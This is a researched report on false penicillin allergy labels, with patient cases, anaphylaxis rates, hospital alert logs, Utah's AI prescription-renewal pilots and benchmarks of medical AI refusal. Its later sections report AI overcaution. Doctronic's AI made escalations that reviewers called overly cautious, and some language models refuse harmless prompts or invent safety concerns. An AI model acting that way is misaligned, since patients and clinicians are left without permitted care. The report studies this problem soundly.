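No test had shown Birch's label to be false. A rash more than 25 years earlier would score 0 or 1 on PEN-FAST, which corresponds to a chance of about 5% or less of a positive allergy test. On the day of the procedure, her team had to choose between a drug listed as an allergy in her record and one that was not. Assessing the label beforehand would have been better, and was possible because the procedure was elective.

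The hospital trust had no pathway for delabelling inpatients. Bower asked the local integrated care board, which plans the area's health services, whether it would commission one. Bower cited SPACE, a small study, as evidence that non-specialists can do the work safely. The board replied in July 2026 that it was developing a service using existing pharmacy, primary care and allergy staff, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *ICB to use pharmacists for penicillin allergy de-labelling following patient death*.

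A nurse arranging funding for the care of Oriel Vasey, an 88-year-old with Alzheimer's disease, reused a previous patient's form and left that person's penicillin allergy on it. The form was meant only for funding decisions, but the allergy ended up in Vasey's clinical record. Doctors then ruled out penicillin, the first-line antibiotic, several times.

Her family told clinicians that she had taken penicillin before and it had worked well. Her GP could not amend the entry on their word, because it had come from an official source and changing it seemed riskier than leaving it. She died in March 2025 of sepsis from an infected pressure sore. The coroner, Abigail Combes, concluded in *Oriel Vasey* (2026) that the error had led to suboptimal care, but found no evidence that it changed the outcome.

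The GP's caution would have made sense if the form had recorded a witnessed reaction. The family had better evidence, since they knew of doses she had tolerated, but the form carried more authority. Software that ranks sources by how official they are would make the same mistake.

### Penicillin given: Margaret McNaughton and a nursing home resident

Margaret McNaughton went into New Cross Hospital in Wolverhampton on 2 December 2024 with breathing difficulties. She had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. The hospital notes listed "no known drug allergies", and she had reportedly told the paramedics and the triage nurse that she had none. A locum doctor who had not seen or spoken to her prescribed intravenous co-amoxiclav, which combines amoxicillin with clavulanic acid. She had a cardiac arrest within 25 minutes of receiving it. Staff resuscitated her, but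 she died eleven days later.

Margaret McNaughton was allergic to penicillin. The hospital's web portal had listed the allergy since May 2023, and staff could also see it in her GP record through the same portal. The coroner, Joanne Lees, found no evidence that the doctor had checked either. In *Margaret McNaughton* (2025), Lees called this a gross failure and concluded that neglect had contributed to the death. McNaughton died of respiratory failure due to COPD, with cardiac arrest due to penicillin anaphylaxis as a contributing condition.

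The label was missing from the record the prescriber saw, although the allergy was on file elsewhere. A hard constraint would have stopped the order only if it checked the portal as well as the hospital notes. Asking the patient again might not have helped, because she had already denied any allergies twice.

The hospital later told staff to confirm allergy status from two sources. Lees inferred from the hospital's emails and audit that similar incidents had continued, and she objected that the instruction was not part of any formal policy.

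In the fourth case, the record listed an allergy to the wrong drug. NHS England's *National patient safety alert* (2025) warns that staff have been recording penicillin allergies as allergies to penicillamine, which treats Wilson's disease and severe rheumatoid arthritis and is not an antibiotic. Some systems let staff search for allergens by drug name, but penicillin is the name of a group, so a search for "penicill" finds only penicillamine. Other systems show drugs and groups in one alphabetical list, with penicillamine just above penicillin. The error then spreads when systems share records.

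NHS England found 315 relevant reports from 2021 to 2023. One described a nursing home resident with a known penicillin allergy who received penicillin for an infection, had an anaphylactic reaction and died. The GP record had listed the allergy as penicillamine instead of penicillin. Staff reported that all the other incidents caused low or no harm, although the review also mentions patients who had angioedema or anaphylaxis.

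A hard constraint would not have protected the resident, because the software would have found an allergy to penicillamine, not penicillin. NHS England told organisations to find and review every penicillamine allergy by 20 November 2026. It also warned them not to give a penicillin allergy label to patients who had only had side effects such as nausea, since a bulk correction could add the missing labels but also create many false ones.

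Even a correct allergy label may not protect a patient if the prescriber doesn't realise that a drug contains penicillin. The Royal College of Pathologists published a case in which a patient with documented penicillin anaphylaxis received an antibiotic containing penicillin. According to the report, brand names can hide what a product contains. Software that matches ingredients handles this problem well, and in such cases a strict block has a clear advantage over the prescriber's memory.

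### How often penicillins cause anaphylaxis or death

Four cases cannot show how common either error is. For that, researchers need to know how many people took each drug.

*Penicillin Allergy Testing and Delabeling for Patients Who Are Prescribed Penicillin* (Providencia, Aali and colleagues, 2024) cites Kaiser data showing one case of anaphylaxis per 255,320 oral courses of penicillin and one per 123,792 injected courses. Most people in such figures have no allergy label, because prescribers usually give labelled patients a different antibiotic. The risk for someone with a true allergy is far higher.

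*Incidence and nature of adverse reactions to antibiotics used as endocarditis prophylaxis* (Thornhill, Dayer and colleagues, 2015) counted deaths reported in England through the Yellow Card scheme, which collects suspected side effects for the UK medicines regulator. From 1963 to 2014, reports linked 73 deaths to amoxicillin, or about 0.11 per million courses. Only 18 of the 73 involved the immune system or an allergic skin disorder. For clindamycin, a common substitute, the rate was about 11 per million courses, a hundred times as high. Most of those deaths involved *C. difficile* or other gut disorders.

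Clindamycin is not clearly safer for allergic reactions either. Two of its 53 reported deaths were from allergic reactions, about 0.4 per million courses, compared with 0.03 for amoxicillin. Two deaths are too few for a reliable rate, and most people with known penicillin allergies were not taking amoxicillin.

Thornhill and colleagues were mainly interested in single doses given before dental work to prevent endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining. Patients at risk used to receive 3 g of amoxicillin, or 600 mg of clindamycin if they reported a penicillin allergy.

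| Single dose before dental work | Estimated doses | Reported deaths | Deaths per million doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin | 2,961,900 | 0 | 0 |
| Clindamycin | 1,193,502 | 15 | 12.6 |

*C. difficile* caused 12 of the 15 deaths. The number of doses is uncertain because the researchers had to extrapolate from prescriptions after 2004 to earlier decades. A French study, *Antibiotic prophylaxis for the prevention of infective endocarditis for dental procedures*, found no deaths from either drug used for this purpose and no *C. difficile* infections after clindamycin. Guidelines have nevertheless moved away from clindamycin. *An important change in infective endocarditis prevention guidance* reports that European and Scottish bodies now recommend clarithromycin or azithromycin for patients with a history of penicillin allergy. This change may reduce the harm from false labels, but it does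 not remove the labels.

England's guideline body, NICE, advised against these preventive doses altogether in 2008, partly because of an estimate that penicillin would kill 20 people per million doses. *Endocarditis prevention* traces that figure to data from 1968 and 1984 that covered every type of penicillin, at any dose and by any route. At that rate, the 2.96 million amoxicillin doses would have caused about 59 deaths. Even if clinicians had reported only a quarter of them, about 15 should have appeared in the Yellow Card data. NICE also doubted whether the antibiotics prevented endocarditis, so its advice did not depend on this number alone, but the inflated estimate of allergic deaths helped justify withholding a drug from people with no allergy label.

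No deaths were reported in 2.96 million doses, so the upper 95% limit on the risk is about one death per million doses, or higher if some deaths went unreported. *Allergy to penicillin and betalactam antibiotics* cites an English study that found one fatal anaphylaxis from oral amoxicillin in 35 years and about 100 million courses.

### Anaphylaxis during surgery

The best data on teicoplanin come from NAP6, the Royal College of Anaesthetists' sixth national audit. Over one year, it collected reports of life-threatening and fatal anaphylaxis around the time of surgery from every NHS hospital in the UK, and separate surveys estimated how many patients received each drug. An expert panel decided which drug had caused each reaction. The figures below come from *Antibiotics*, a chapter of the audit's report.

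| Antibiotic | Reactions in a year | Patients given the drug | Reactions per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teicoplanin | 36 | 219,621 | 16.4 |
| Co-amoxiclav | 46 | 532,580 | 8.7 |
| Vancomycin | 1 | 17,648 | 5.7 |
| Flucloxacillin | 2 | 211,973 | 0.94 |
| Cefuroxime (a cephalosporin) | 4 | 424,143 | 0.94 |
| Gentamicin | 3 | 616,899 | 0.49 |

Teicoplanin, which Birch received instead of flucloxacillin, caused anaphylaxis about 17 times as often as flucloxacillin. The flucloxacillin rate is based on only two cases, but even the top of its 95% interval, about 3.4 per 100,000, is roughly a fifth of the teicoplanin rate. Teicoplanin caused anaphylaxis a little under twice as often as co-amoxiclav. Whether a substitute carries more risk of anaphylaxis therefore depends on which penicillin it replaces.

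Bower's report gives the risk of a severe reaction to teicoplanin as 0.1–1%, which is 6 to 60 times the NAP6 rate of 0.016%. Her range may include milder reactions, and NAP6 probably undercounted. Cook and Harper, in *Anaesthesia, surgery and life-threatening allergic reactions*, estimate that the true rate of anaphylaxis during surgery could be 70% higher, because the audit excluded many late or incomplete cases. An undercount of that size would raise the NAP6 rate for teicoplanin to about 0.03%.

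Twenty of the 36 people who reacted to teicoplanin had said before surgery that they were allergic to penicillin, and one of the 20 died. Allergy clinics later removed the penicillin label from at least three of them. If nine in ten of the 20 labels were false, about 18 reactions in a single year followed an over-refusal. By comparison, the audit's panel judged that better communication of an allergy history would have prevented two cases.

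The comparison makes over-refusal look worse than it is. The two preventable cases occurred even though anaesthetists were already avoiding penicillin in most labelled patients. Without that precaution, there would have been more.

### Is the substitute safer for a labelled patient?

For a patient whose label is false, flucloxacillin carries the same low risk as it does for anyone else. Switching that patient to teicoplanin adds about 15 cases of anaphylaxis per 100,000 patients, so the rule increases the harm it is meant to prevent. For a patient who is truly allergic, teicoplanin is much safer. Nobody knows before a test whether a labelled patient is allergic, so the useful comparison is between the average risk of each drug across all labelled patients.

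NAP6 allows a rough estimate of the reaction rate for teicoplanin. Allergy history influenced the choice of drug for about a quarter of the patients who received teicoplanin or vancomycin. If that share applies to teicoplanin alone, about 55,000 patients received it because of their allergy history, and the 20 reactions among them give a rate of 36 per 100,000. The rate for everyone else would be about 10 per 100,000. The rates may differ because people who report one drug allergy are more prone to others, or because the survey missed some labelled patients.

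Providencia and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 26,595 people labelled allergic to penicillin who took a supervised dose, none of whom died. The pooled estimate for anaphylaxis was 0.03%, or 30 per 100,000, which is close to the teicoplanin figure. However, the studies recorded 80 cases among the 26,595 people, or 0.3%, which is ten times the pooled estimate. A few studies probably supplied most of the cases and received little weight in the pooling. Clinicians had also screened many of these people first, so the risk for unscreened patients could be higher.

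On anaphylaxis alone, the evidence does not support giving flucloxacillin to every labelled patient without asking any questions. This fits Bower's view that teicoplanin was appropriate for Birch on the day. For someone with a distant childhood rash, the safer drug depends on how often truly allergic patients with such a mild history would have anaphylaxis, which nobody has measured well. If the chance of true allergy is 1%, flucloxacillin is safer as long as fewer than about 1 in 28 of those allergic patients would have anaphylaxis. If the chance is 5%, the threshold is about 1 in 140.

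An oral challenge removes most of this uncertainty and moves the risk to a planned, supervised dose in someone who is awake. Under anaesthesia, a patient cannot report feeling unwell, and blood pressure fell in every NAP6 patient. Anaesthetists sometimes give a small test dose just before the full one, but the audit found no evidence that this prevented reactions or made them milder.

If there is no time for a penicillin challenge, a different substitute may be enough. Cefuroxime caused anaphylaxis at the same low rate as flucloxacillin. Most of the patients given cefuroxime had no penicillin allergy label, but anaphylaxis did not rise significantly among labelled patients after Kaiser removed its cephalosporin warning.

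### What incident reports miss

Case reports are good evidence of how records fail. A cohort study could not have shown that a search for "penicill" hides the right answer, or that a funding form can add an allergy to a patient's record. One well-documented case is enough to show that a fault exists and to justify fixing it.

A count of reports cannot rank risks. *Global Burden of Drug‐Induced Anaphylaxis Associated With 33 Classes of Antibiotics (1968–2024)* analysed 144,820 reports of anaphylaxis, and penicillins, other beta-lactams and quinolones accounted for about 85% of them. These are also among the most widely used antibiotics, so the total is a poor measure of the danger of a single dose. In NAP6, co-amoxiclav caused more reactions than teicoplanin, but teicoplanin was almost twice as risky per patient. The 315 penicillamine reports have the same limitation, because NHS England does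 not know how many patients had the wrong entry or how many errors staff never noticed.

McCall, Bunch and colleagues (2018), in *The incidence, characteristics, management and outcomes of anaphylaxis in pregnancy*, show how to get a proper rate. Every consultant-led maternity unit in the UK returned a monthly card even when it had nothing to report, so the researchers could tell a month without cases from a missing reply. They found 37 cases of anaphylaxis in about 2.3 million maternities over three years. Two of the women had a known penicillin allergy and had received co-amoxiclav, which is about one such error per million maternities. One of the two deaths was due to co-amoxiclav, though the researchers do not say whether that woman had a known allergy.

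Ordinary reporting misses many cases even of anaphylaxis, which is easy to notice and to link to a drug. In NAP6, 92% of antibiotic reactions began within ten minutes of the dose. Yet Cook and Harper found that staff reported only 70% of all the audit's cases to their hospital's incident system and 24% to the Yellow Card scheme. In Birch's case, nobody completed an incident report on the day, and the hospital failed to keep one of the anaesthetic charts and some of the equipment data.

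Clinicians reported deaths from *C. difficile* after clindamycin because they knew the drug could cause it. But a Yellow Card records a suspected reaction to a drug, not the false label that led to the prescription. If 6% of the UK's roughly 68 million people have a label, the British general practice cohort's estimate for substitute drugs comes to about 370 extra *C. difficile* cases a year. The true number could be far lower, but even if the estimate were right, an incident database would contain few of these cases under "allergy record".

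Visible deaths from a treatment can also lead health authorities to restrict it even when restricting it does far more harm. Regular penicillin injections prevent repeat attacks of rheumatic fever, which can permanently damage the heart valves. Providencia and colleagues report that isolated cases of anaphylaxis and death after these injections have led some programmes to stop giving them and some countries to ban the drug. Rheumatic heart disease killed an estimated 305,000 people in 2015.

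## Alert logs: what clinicians do with allergy warnings, and what changes when software acts alone

Hospital software records each allergy warning it displays and how the prescriber responded. Unlike incident reports, these logs show how many times an error could have happened. In most logs, prescribers dismiss the great majority of allergy warnings, usually but not always for good reasons.

### How software matches an order to the allergy list

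Suppose a doctor orders amoxicillin for the invented woman with pneumonia, whose record reads "penicillin: rash". The software looks up the ingredients of the order, so that a brand name or a combination such as co-amoxiclav still counts as amoxicillin. It then compares them with each coded entry in her allergy list:

1. It looks for the same drug. An entry for amoxicillin would match exactly.
2. It looks for the same drug class. Amoxicillin is a penicillin, so her order matches here.
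3. It checks a table of drugs that might cross-react. If the doctor ordered a cephalosporin instead, her entry could match at this step.
4. If the system takes severity into account, it checks the recorded reaction before deciding how strongly to warn.

At the Alabama hospital that Masud and colleagues studied, about nine in ten allergy alerts concerned a drug other than the one in the allergy entry. Of all alerts, 65.8% came from a shared drug class, 24.5% from the cross-reactivity table, and only 9.7% from an exact match.

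Cross-reactivity tables can be out of date. Doctors once believed that 8–10% of people allergic to penicillin would also react to cephalosporins. Olans and colleagues put the figure at 2% for people with a positive penicillin skin test and 1% for people with an unverified history. The Alabama table also linked furosemide, a diuretic, to the antibiotic Bactrim because both are sulfonamides, but Abu Esba and colleagues describe cross-allergy between sulfonamide antibiotics and other sulfonamides as largely theoretical.

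The software often can't check severity because staff leave those fields blank. It may also find no match, and so show no warning, if a nurse types an allergy as free text or mistakenly picks penicillamine instead of penicillin from the menu.

### How often prescribers override the warning

Three studies of hospital logs give an idea of the scale: *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues, 2015), *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, and a study by Masud and colleagues.

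| Study | Setting | Alerts | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masud and colleagues | A 1,306-bed hospital in Alabama, 2023 | 101,492 drug allergy alerts | 98.9% |
| Topaz and colleagues | Two academic hospitals in Boston, 2004–2013 | 342,338 opioid allergy alerts | 89.7% in 2013, up from earlier years |
| *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* | Two Saudi hospitals | 4,446,730 medication alerts of all kinds | 95% |

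Opioids caused more than half of the Alabama alerts, but prescribers also overrode 98.7% of alerts for penicillins and 97.8% of those for cephalosporins.

Override rates above 90% are common but not universal. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found that prescribers overrode between 46% and 95% of drug allergy alerts. Some of this variation is probably due to how each hospital configures its software, since a system that warns only when the prescribed drug exactly matches the recorded allergy should produce fewer alerts that prescribers can safely dismiss.

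An override also does not always lead to a dose, because the doctor may then cancel the order or a pharmacist may stop it later. The Alabama figures are counts of alerts, not patients. The average patient triggered 11, so a few people with long allergy lists and many prescriptions can account for a large share of the total.

### Whether the overrides were right

Elkhalifa and colleagues report that prescribers judged most of their own overrides appropriate. Independent reviewers, who are a better guide, mostly agreed. They rated between 63% and 100% of allergy overrides as appropriate across the studies in the systematic review. At the lower end, they judged more than a third inappropriate.

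The Saudi review of 307 alerts was less reassuring. It found that allergy warnings were the type prescribers most often overrode inappropriately. The sample was far smaller than the 4.4 million alerts in the logs and covered many types of alert, so it can't give a precise error rate for allergy warnings.

Abu Esba and colleagues cite a review of hospital allergy alerts in which adverse events followed 0–6% of overrides. The harm seems to be concentrated in inappropriate overrides. Masud and colleagues cite research that linked these to a sixfold increase in the risk of adverse drug events.

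In 70% of the alerts in the Alabama logs, the patient had received the same drug before, which may explain why so many overrides are harmless. Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital might be able to suppress 52–70% of its allergy alerts by assuming that these patients tolerate the drug.

The upper figure overstates the evidence of tolerance. The patient had received the drug after someone recorded the allergy in only 52% of alerts. In another 18%, the patient had received it only before the allergy was recorded, and one of those doses may have caused the recorded reaction. Even a later dose is only indirect evidence of tolerance, because the study did not check what happened to the patient afterwards.

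Overriding a false alert does not correct the allergy record, so the same warning appears with the next order. Alabama prescribers could choose "Allergy information not correct" as their reason for an override, but they did so for only 469 of 100,418 overrides. They chose "Interaction noted, will take precautions" 42,317 times.

### How false warnings weaken true ones

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from seeing too many warnings. Inpatient prescribers at the two Saudi hospitals received 323 alerts for every 100 drugs they ordered. A prescriber who has dismissed hundreds of false alerts may start dismissing alerts without reading them, and then prescribe a drug that the system correctly warned against.

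A high override rate alone doesn't prove that this is happening. If prescribers accept a share *a* of alerts and a share *t* of alerts are true, then even perfect judgement would leave them overriding at least

1 − *a* ÷ *t*

of the true ones. The Alabama prescribers accepted 1.3% of penicillin alerts. If 9.3% of those alerts were true, as among the labelled patients who were tested in Australia, prescribers must have overridden at least 86% of the true alerts. But the share of true alerts was probably lower, because many patients had already taken the drug and because doctors who notice a worrying label often don't order penicillin in the first place. If 2% were true, the minimum falls to 35%. If 1.3% or fewer were true, prescribers could have caught every one.

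The pattern of overrides is more worrying than the total because it suggests that prescribers were not reading the alerts closely. They accepted about 1.5% of alerts for potentially life-threatening reactions, only slightly more than the 1.1% they accepted for other reactions. Drugs the patient had never received also called for much more caution, but prescribers accepted 1.2% of those alerts, compared with 1.0% of the rest.

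Doctors at the hospital told Masud and colleagues that they often expect a false alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option, to get past it. In the Saudi logs, 37.7% of overrides had no recorded reason. A designer who treats override reasons as evidence about the patient's allergy would be relying on many answers that doctors gave without thinking.

Molloy and colleagues cite an earlier study in which clinicians overrode more than 70% of alerts for immune-mediated and potentially life-threatening reactions. Some of those overrides were surely justified, since the record can be wrong about severe reactions too. These logs can't prove that false alerts caused the bad overrides, because time pressure or poor training could have contributed. Still, the incident behind the Saudi co-signature rule fits that explanation, because three people who should have caught each other's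 mistakes all bypassed the warning.

### What a harder stop does

The obvious remedy is to make the warning harder to dismiss, as the Saudi co-signature rule does. Abu Esba and colleagues' account shows that defining such a rule takes a lot of judgement.

The recorded symptoms that their task force classed as severe include anaphylaxis, low blood pressure and Stevens–Johnson syndrome, but also palpitations, chest pain and fainting, which have many causes besides allergy. A doctor whose order is blocked can cancel it instead of seeking the second signature. If the second prescriber approves, the software orders an anaphylaxis kit for the patient.

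Limiting the rule to exact matches avoids many needless blocks, but a doctor who ordered flucloxacillin, another penicillin, for someone who had anaphylaxis after amoxicillin would see only the ordinary alert.

Requiring a second signature should reduce careless overrides, because another person has to review the case. But it also takes time, and a patient with sepsis needs antibiotics quickly. At night, a second prescriber may be hard to find. The first doctor might choose a substitute antibiotic to avoid the wait, and the log would record a cancelled order, which looks like a success.

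There is little evidence on how often allergy stops delay needed treatment, partly because few hospitals use them. Abu Esba and colleagues planned two years of monitoring after the rule took effect in 2023, but their 2024 article contains no results. Under the plan, a pharmacist and an allergist will judge whether each approved or cancelled order was appropriate, and will examine the clinical consequences of each cancellation. Few studies of allergy alerts have looked at what happened to patients whose doctors followed the warning.

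### When software obeys the record

Soft alerts can work on unreliable records because clinicians can override them. An AI system that followed the record without a clinician's judgment would act on every error in it. This is an inference from the logs, and none of these studies tested it. Alabama prescribers accepted 1,074 of 101,492 alerts in 2023. Software that treated every alert as a hard constraint would have blocked the order every time, including the roughly half of cases in which the patient had already received the same drug since the allergy was recorded.

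Replacing the clinician with software removes fatigue as well as judgement, so the 300th alert of the day can be checked as carefully as the first. The software could search for earlier doses, look in a second record system and ask the patient what happened. In Margaret McNaughton's case, software with access to the hospital's portal could have found her allergy in seconds. Replacing the clinician could reduce both kinds of error if the software makes these checks, but not if it only enforces the entry.

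Training an AI system on clinicians' past decisions would create a different problem. A model that overrode every alert would agree with the Alabama prescribers 98.9% of the time but offer no protection to anyone with a true allergy. Developers would need data on what happened to the patients, which click logs don't contain.

### AI prescribing in Utah

Utah has gone further than most places in letting AI handle prescriptions. State and federal laws don't technically allow this, but Utah waived its own requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

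Doctronic's renewal pilot is the best documented. The company's October 2025 agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sets out three phases. In the first, physicians review each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, they review every decision afterwards, and in the third, they check a monthly sample of 5–10%. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a later change that slows the move to the second phase. Each group of medicines now advances separately, once 250 prescriptions in that group have been filled and the office approves.

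The AI can renew only drugs on an approved list, which originally had 192 entries and included no antibiotics. The state has since removed two entries, butalbital and flecainide. The AI can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It must pass a case to a physician if the information conflicts, the case is too complex or the patient may be having a complication from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

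The agreement covers recorded allergies in a single line, which requires the AI to confirm the patient's "current allergy status and any new sensitivities" as one of eight steps in its assessment. It has no separate rule for old or vague labels. If a patient denies a recorded allergy, the general rule on conflicting information should send the case to a physician, so the label is more a trigger for review than a hard constraint.

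However, the label may be missing from the pharmacy data the AI checks. In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring access to the patient's full health record or a telehealth visit. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one of these and record their reasons if they refuse. Full records would supply some missing labels but also add false ones.

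Results from the pilot's first five months include an estimate of over-refusal, which hospital alert logs lack. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and in 97% of those, at least one of up to two reviewing physicians agreed. It declined to do so in the other 28%, and the physicians called 31% of its clinical escalations "overly cautious".

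If those percentages apply to all the cases, the AI was too cautious in about 9 of every 100 requests (28% × 31%) and recommended a renewal that neither physician supported in about 2 (72% × 3%). These are rough figures from a small sample, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review. A needless escalation does less harm than a refusal, because a physician can still renew the drug.

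Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response. That would reduce over-refusal but could also increase wrong approvals, so the company would need to track both. The state's agreements are meant to ensure that a company gains nothing by escalating less, but a system that completes more renewals is still more useful to its owner.

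About three months after launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Outside testers did find weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misleading the AI. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter objecting that the board had learned of the agreement only after the fact. The board called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, but the state kept it running and set up a joint working group.

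Seven months into the programme, physicians were still approving every renewal. The agreement's first term ended in October 2026. The state's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes extending the agreement as a separate decision and doesn't record an extension.

In a later pilot, Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric drugs for stable patients. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports that physicians must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 renewals before the company can move to review after the fact, and with more than 99% of the next 1,000 before it can move to random checks. The system excludes anyone with a psychiatric hospital stay in the past year and immediately hands patients over to a clinician if there are signs of suicidality, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. A third company, August AI, had approval for routine refills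 but had not started by early October 2026.

Nolla Health's pilot, which began in September 2026, lets an AI issue first prescriptions, but only for creams and other topical treatments for acne that isn't severe. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions afterward, each day. After that, a sample is checked weekly. The AI chooses from treatment plans that clinicians approved in advance, and the article gives no details of how it handles recorded allergies.

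First prescriptions are a harder test of allergy handling than renewals. Someone renewing a blood pressure drug has usually taken it for months, which is good evidence that they tolerate it, whatever their allergy list contains. A patient who has an old penicillin allergy label and develops an infection may have no such history. None of the Utah pilots described here has tested an AI system on prescribing for that patient.

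## Experiments on language models: refusal and excess caution in medical tasks

Researchers have given language models thousands of medical tasks in which refusal or excess caution counts as an error. For harmless requests with no safety reminders added to the prompt, refusal rates ranged from 0% to 81%. The rates varied this widely mostly because the researchers asked different things and counted refusals differently. Nearly all of these tests concern the wording of a request or the content of a document. No published experiment appears to measure how often a model withholds the right antibiotic because of a false allergy label.

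Developers have since replaced most of the models in these tests, so the scores may not hold for the systems available at the end of 2026.

### Refusing harmless requests

The highest refusal rates come from *Health-ORSC-Bench* (2026), a test designed to provoke refusals. Zhang, Huang and colleagues collected 2,306 harmful health requests from earlier safety tests and used a model with few safety restrictions to rewrite them as harmless ones. They kept the prompts that at least four of seven other models classified as harmless, which left 31,920 on subjects such as self-harm, drug abuse and medical misinformation. The method follows *OR-Bench* (2024), a general test of over-refusal with 80,000 prompts.

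The January 2026 results cover 30 models. On a hard set of about 1,000 prompts, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B refused 81.1%, GPT-5 refused 66.8%, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 50.1% and Gemini 3 Pro refused 46.9%. Alibaba's Qwen-Max refused 0.1%.

A prompt entered the hard set only if at least 10 of the same 30 models refused it. This rule guarantees an average refusal rate of at least 33% on that set, and the actual average was 42%. The hard set also makes up only about 3% of the benchmark, so a model that refused most of it may have refused a far smaller share of the other prompts.

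Some of the refusals may have been reasonable. The model rewriting the requests had instructions to keep their original intention while avoiding language that could set off a content filter. Fifteen models refused a prompt about how to reinterpret the colours in a skin image so that they support an "illusory" story about pigment cells, which could be a request to fake a diagnosis. Human reviewers checked the categories of a sample of the original requests, but only software screened the rewritten ones.

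Language models almost never refuse ordinary medical questions. In *HealMed* (August 2026), four models each gave 3,600 open-ended answers, 400 in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused 16 times (0.44%), GPT-5.4 twice, o4-mini once and Gemini 3 Flash never. Fourteen of GPT-4o's refusals were in Swahili or Zulu, and no model refused a question in English.

*HealMed* counted a refusal only if the model explicitly declined and gave no substantive information, so a vague reply that sent the patient to a doctor could go uncounted. Poor answers were a much bigger problem than refusals. Across ten models, 10% of English answers and 60% of Zulu answers scored below 3 out of 5.

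In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) put 72 models, released between January 2024 and April 2026, in charge of a simulated robot in a hospital room. The robot received 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medication, and a harmless version of each. GPT-5.4 graded the responses to the harmless versions from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (complete refusal with invented safety concerns). A score of 4 or 5 counted as over-refusal.

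The average over-refusal rate was 11.9%, and 44 of the 72 models were below 10%. A few were far higher, including Llama 3.2 3B at 57.0%, Gemini 2.5 Flash at 46.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 33.5%. These figures leave out milder excess caution, because responses that did only part of the task or asked for needless human confirmation scored 3 and did not count as over-refusals.

### Why the rates differ so much

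| Test | Task | What counted as a refusal | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, hard set, January 2026 | Rewritten harmful requests that at least 10 of the 30 models had refused | Certain keywords in the reply | 0.1% to 81.1% |
| Nakao and Takemoto, models to April 2026 | Harmless instructions to a hospital robot | A score of 4 or 5 from another model | Average 11.9%, highest 57.0% |
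| *HealMed*, August 2026 | Ordinary medical questions | An explicit refusal with nothing useful in it | 0% to 0.44% |

Differences between the models explain little of the gap between the top and bottom rows. The same model, OpenAI's o4-mini, refused 60.3% of the hard prompts but only 0.03% of the ordinary questions. Much of this difference must come from selecting hard prompts that other models had already refused.

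A prescribing system would mostly receive requests like those in the bottom row, because an order for amoxicillin doesn't resemble a request for something dangerous. But a low refusal rate on such requests doesn't show that a model handles allergy labels well. A model that follows a false label still answers, but recommends a fluoroquinolone instead. None of these three ways of counting was designed to detect that as an over-refusal.

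### Whether refusing more makes a model safer

Designers might accept some over-refusal if caution always made models safer. Zhang and colleagues report that *OR-Bench* found a correlation of 0.88 between a model's safety and how often it refused harmless prompts, on a scale where 1 means that ranking the models by either measure gives the same order.

The robot study found almost no such link across all 72 models, where the correlation between unethical responses to harmful instructions and refusals of harmless ones was −0.10. But the correlation was −0.89 among the seven Claude models and −0.82 among the seven Gemini models, so within each family, versions that refused more harmless instructions tended to give fewer unethical responses to harmful ones. One explanation is that developers differ in how well they train models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, while changes between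 one developer's versions often just make a model more or less cautious. This explanation is tentative because each family had only seven models.

Over-refusal does not always make a model safer. Llama 3.2 3B refused 57% of the harmless instructions, but the grader found ethical violations in more than 60% of its responses to the harmful ones.

Nakao and Takemoto also tried adding reminders to the prompt to be responsible and avoid harmful content. In the 17 least safe models, the average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. Over-refusal did not change significantly overall, but in one small medical model, MedGemma 4B, it rose from 7.0% to 96.3%. A hospital that added such a reminder to MedGemma 4B after an incident, and then tested only harmful instructions, would not notice that the model now refused almost all harmless ones.

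### Harm from omission and harm from action

A refusal rate counts every refusal equally, although withholding a vital test matters more than withholding general advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) estimated the harm instead. They took 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in response. Twenty-nine physicians rated the harm that each wrong action could cause if taken, or each right action if omitted. The team then scored 31 models' recommendations.

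The best models made about 12 to 15 severely harmful errors across the 100 cases, and the worst made about 40. Omissions accounted for 76.6% of the severe errors but only 50.2% of all harmful errors. The abstract gives the 76.6% figure, which readers could mistake for the share of all errors.

Part of the imbalance comes from the test itself. Omissions also made up 63.9% of the severe errors of a reference program that chose actions at random. The models' share was about 13 percentage points higher, so they did tend to leave out important actions, but less than their share alone suggests.

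Another reference program offered only reassurance and never recommended a test or treatment. It made at least one severe error in about 29 of the 100 cases, compared with 22 for the worst real model and 9 for the best. By this measure, doing nothing was more dangerous than following any of the models. The worst models still had a higher total number of severe errors than this program, because a model can make several in one case.

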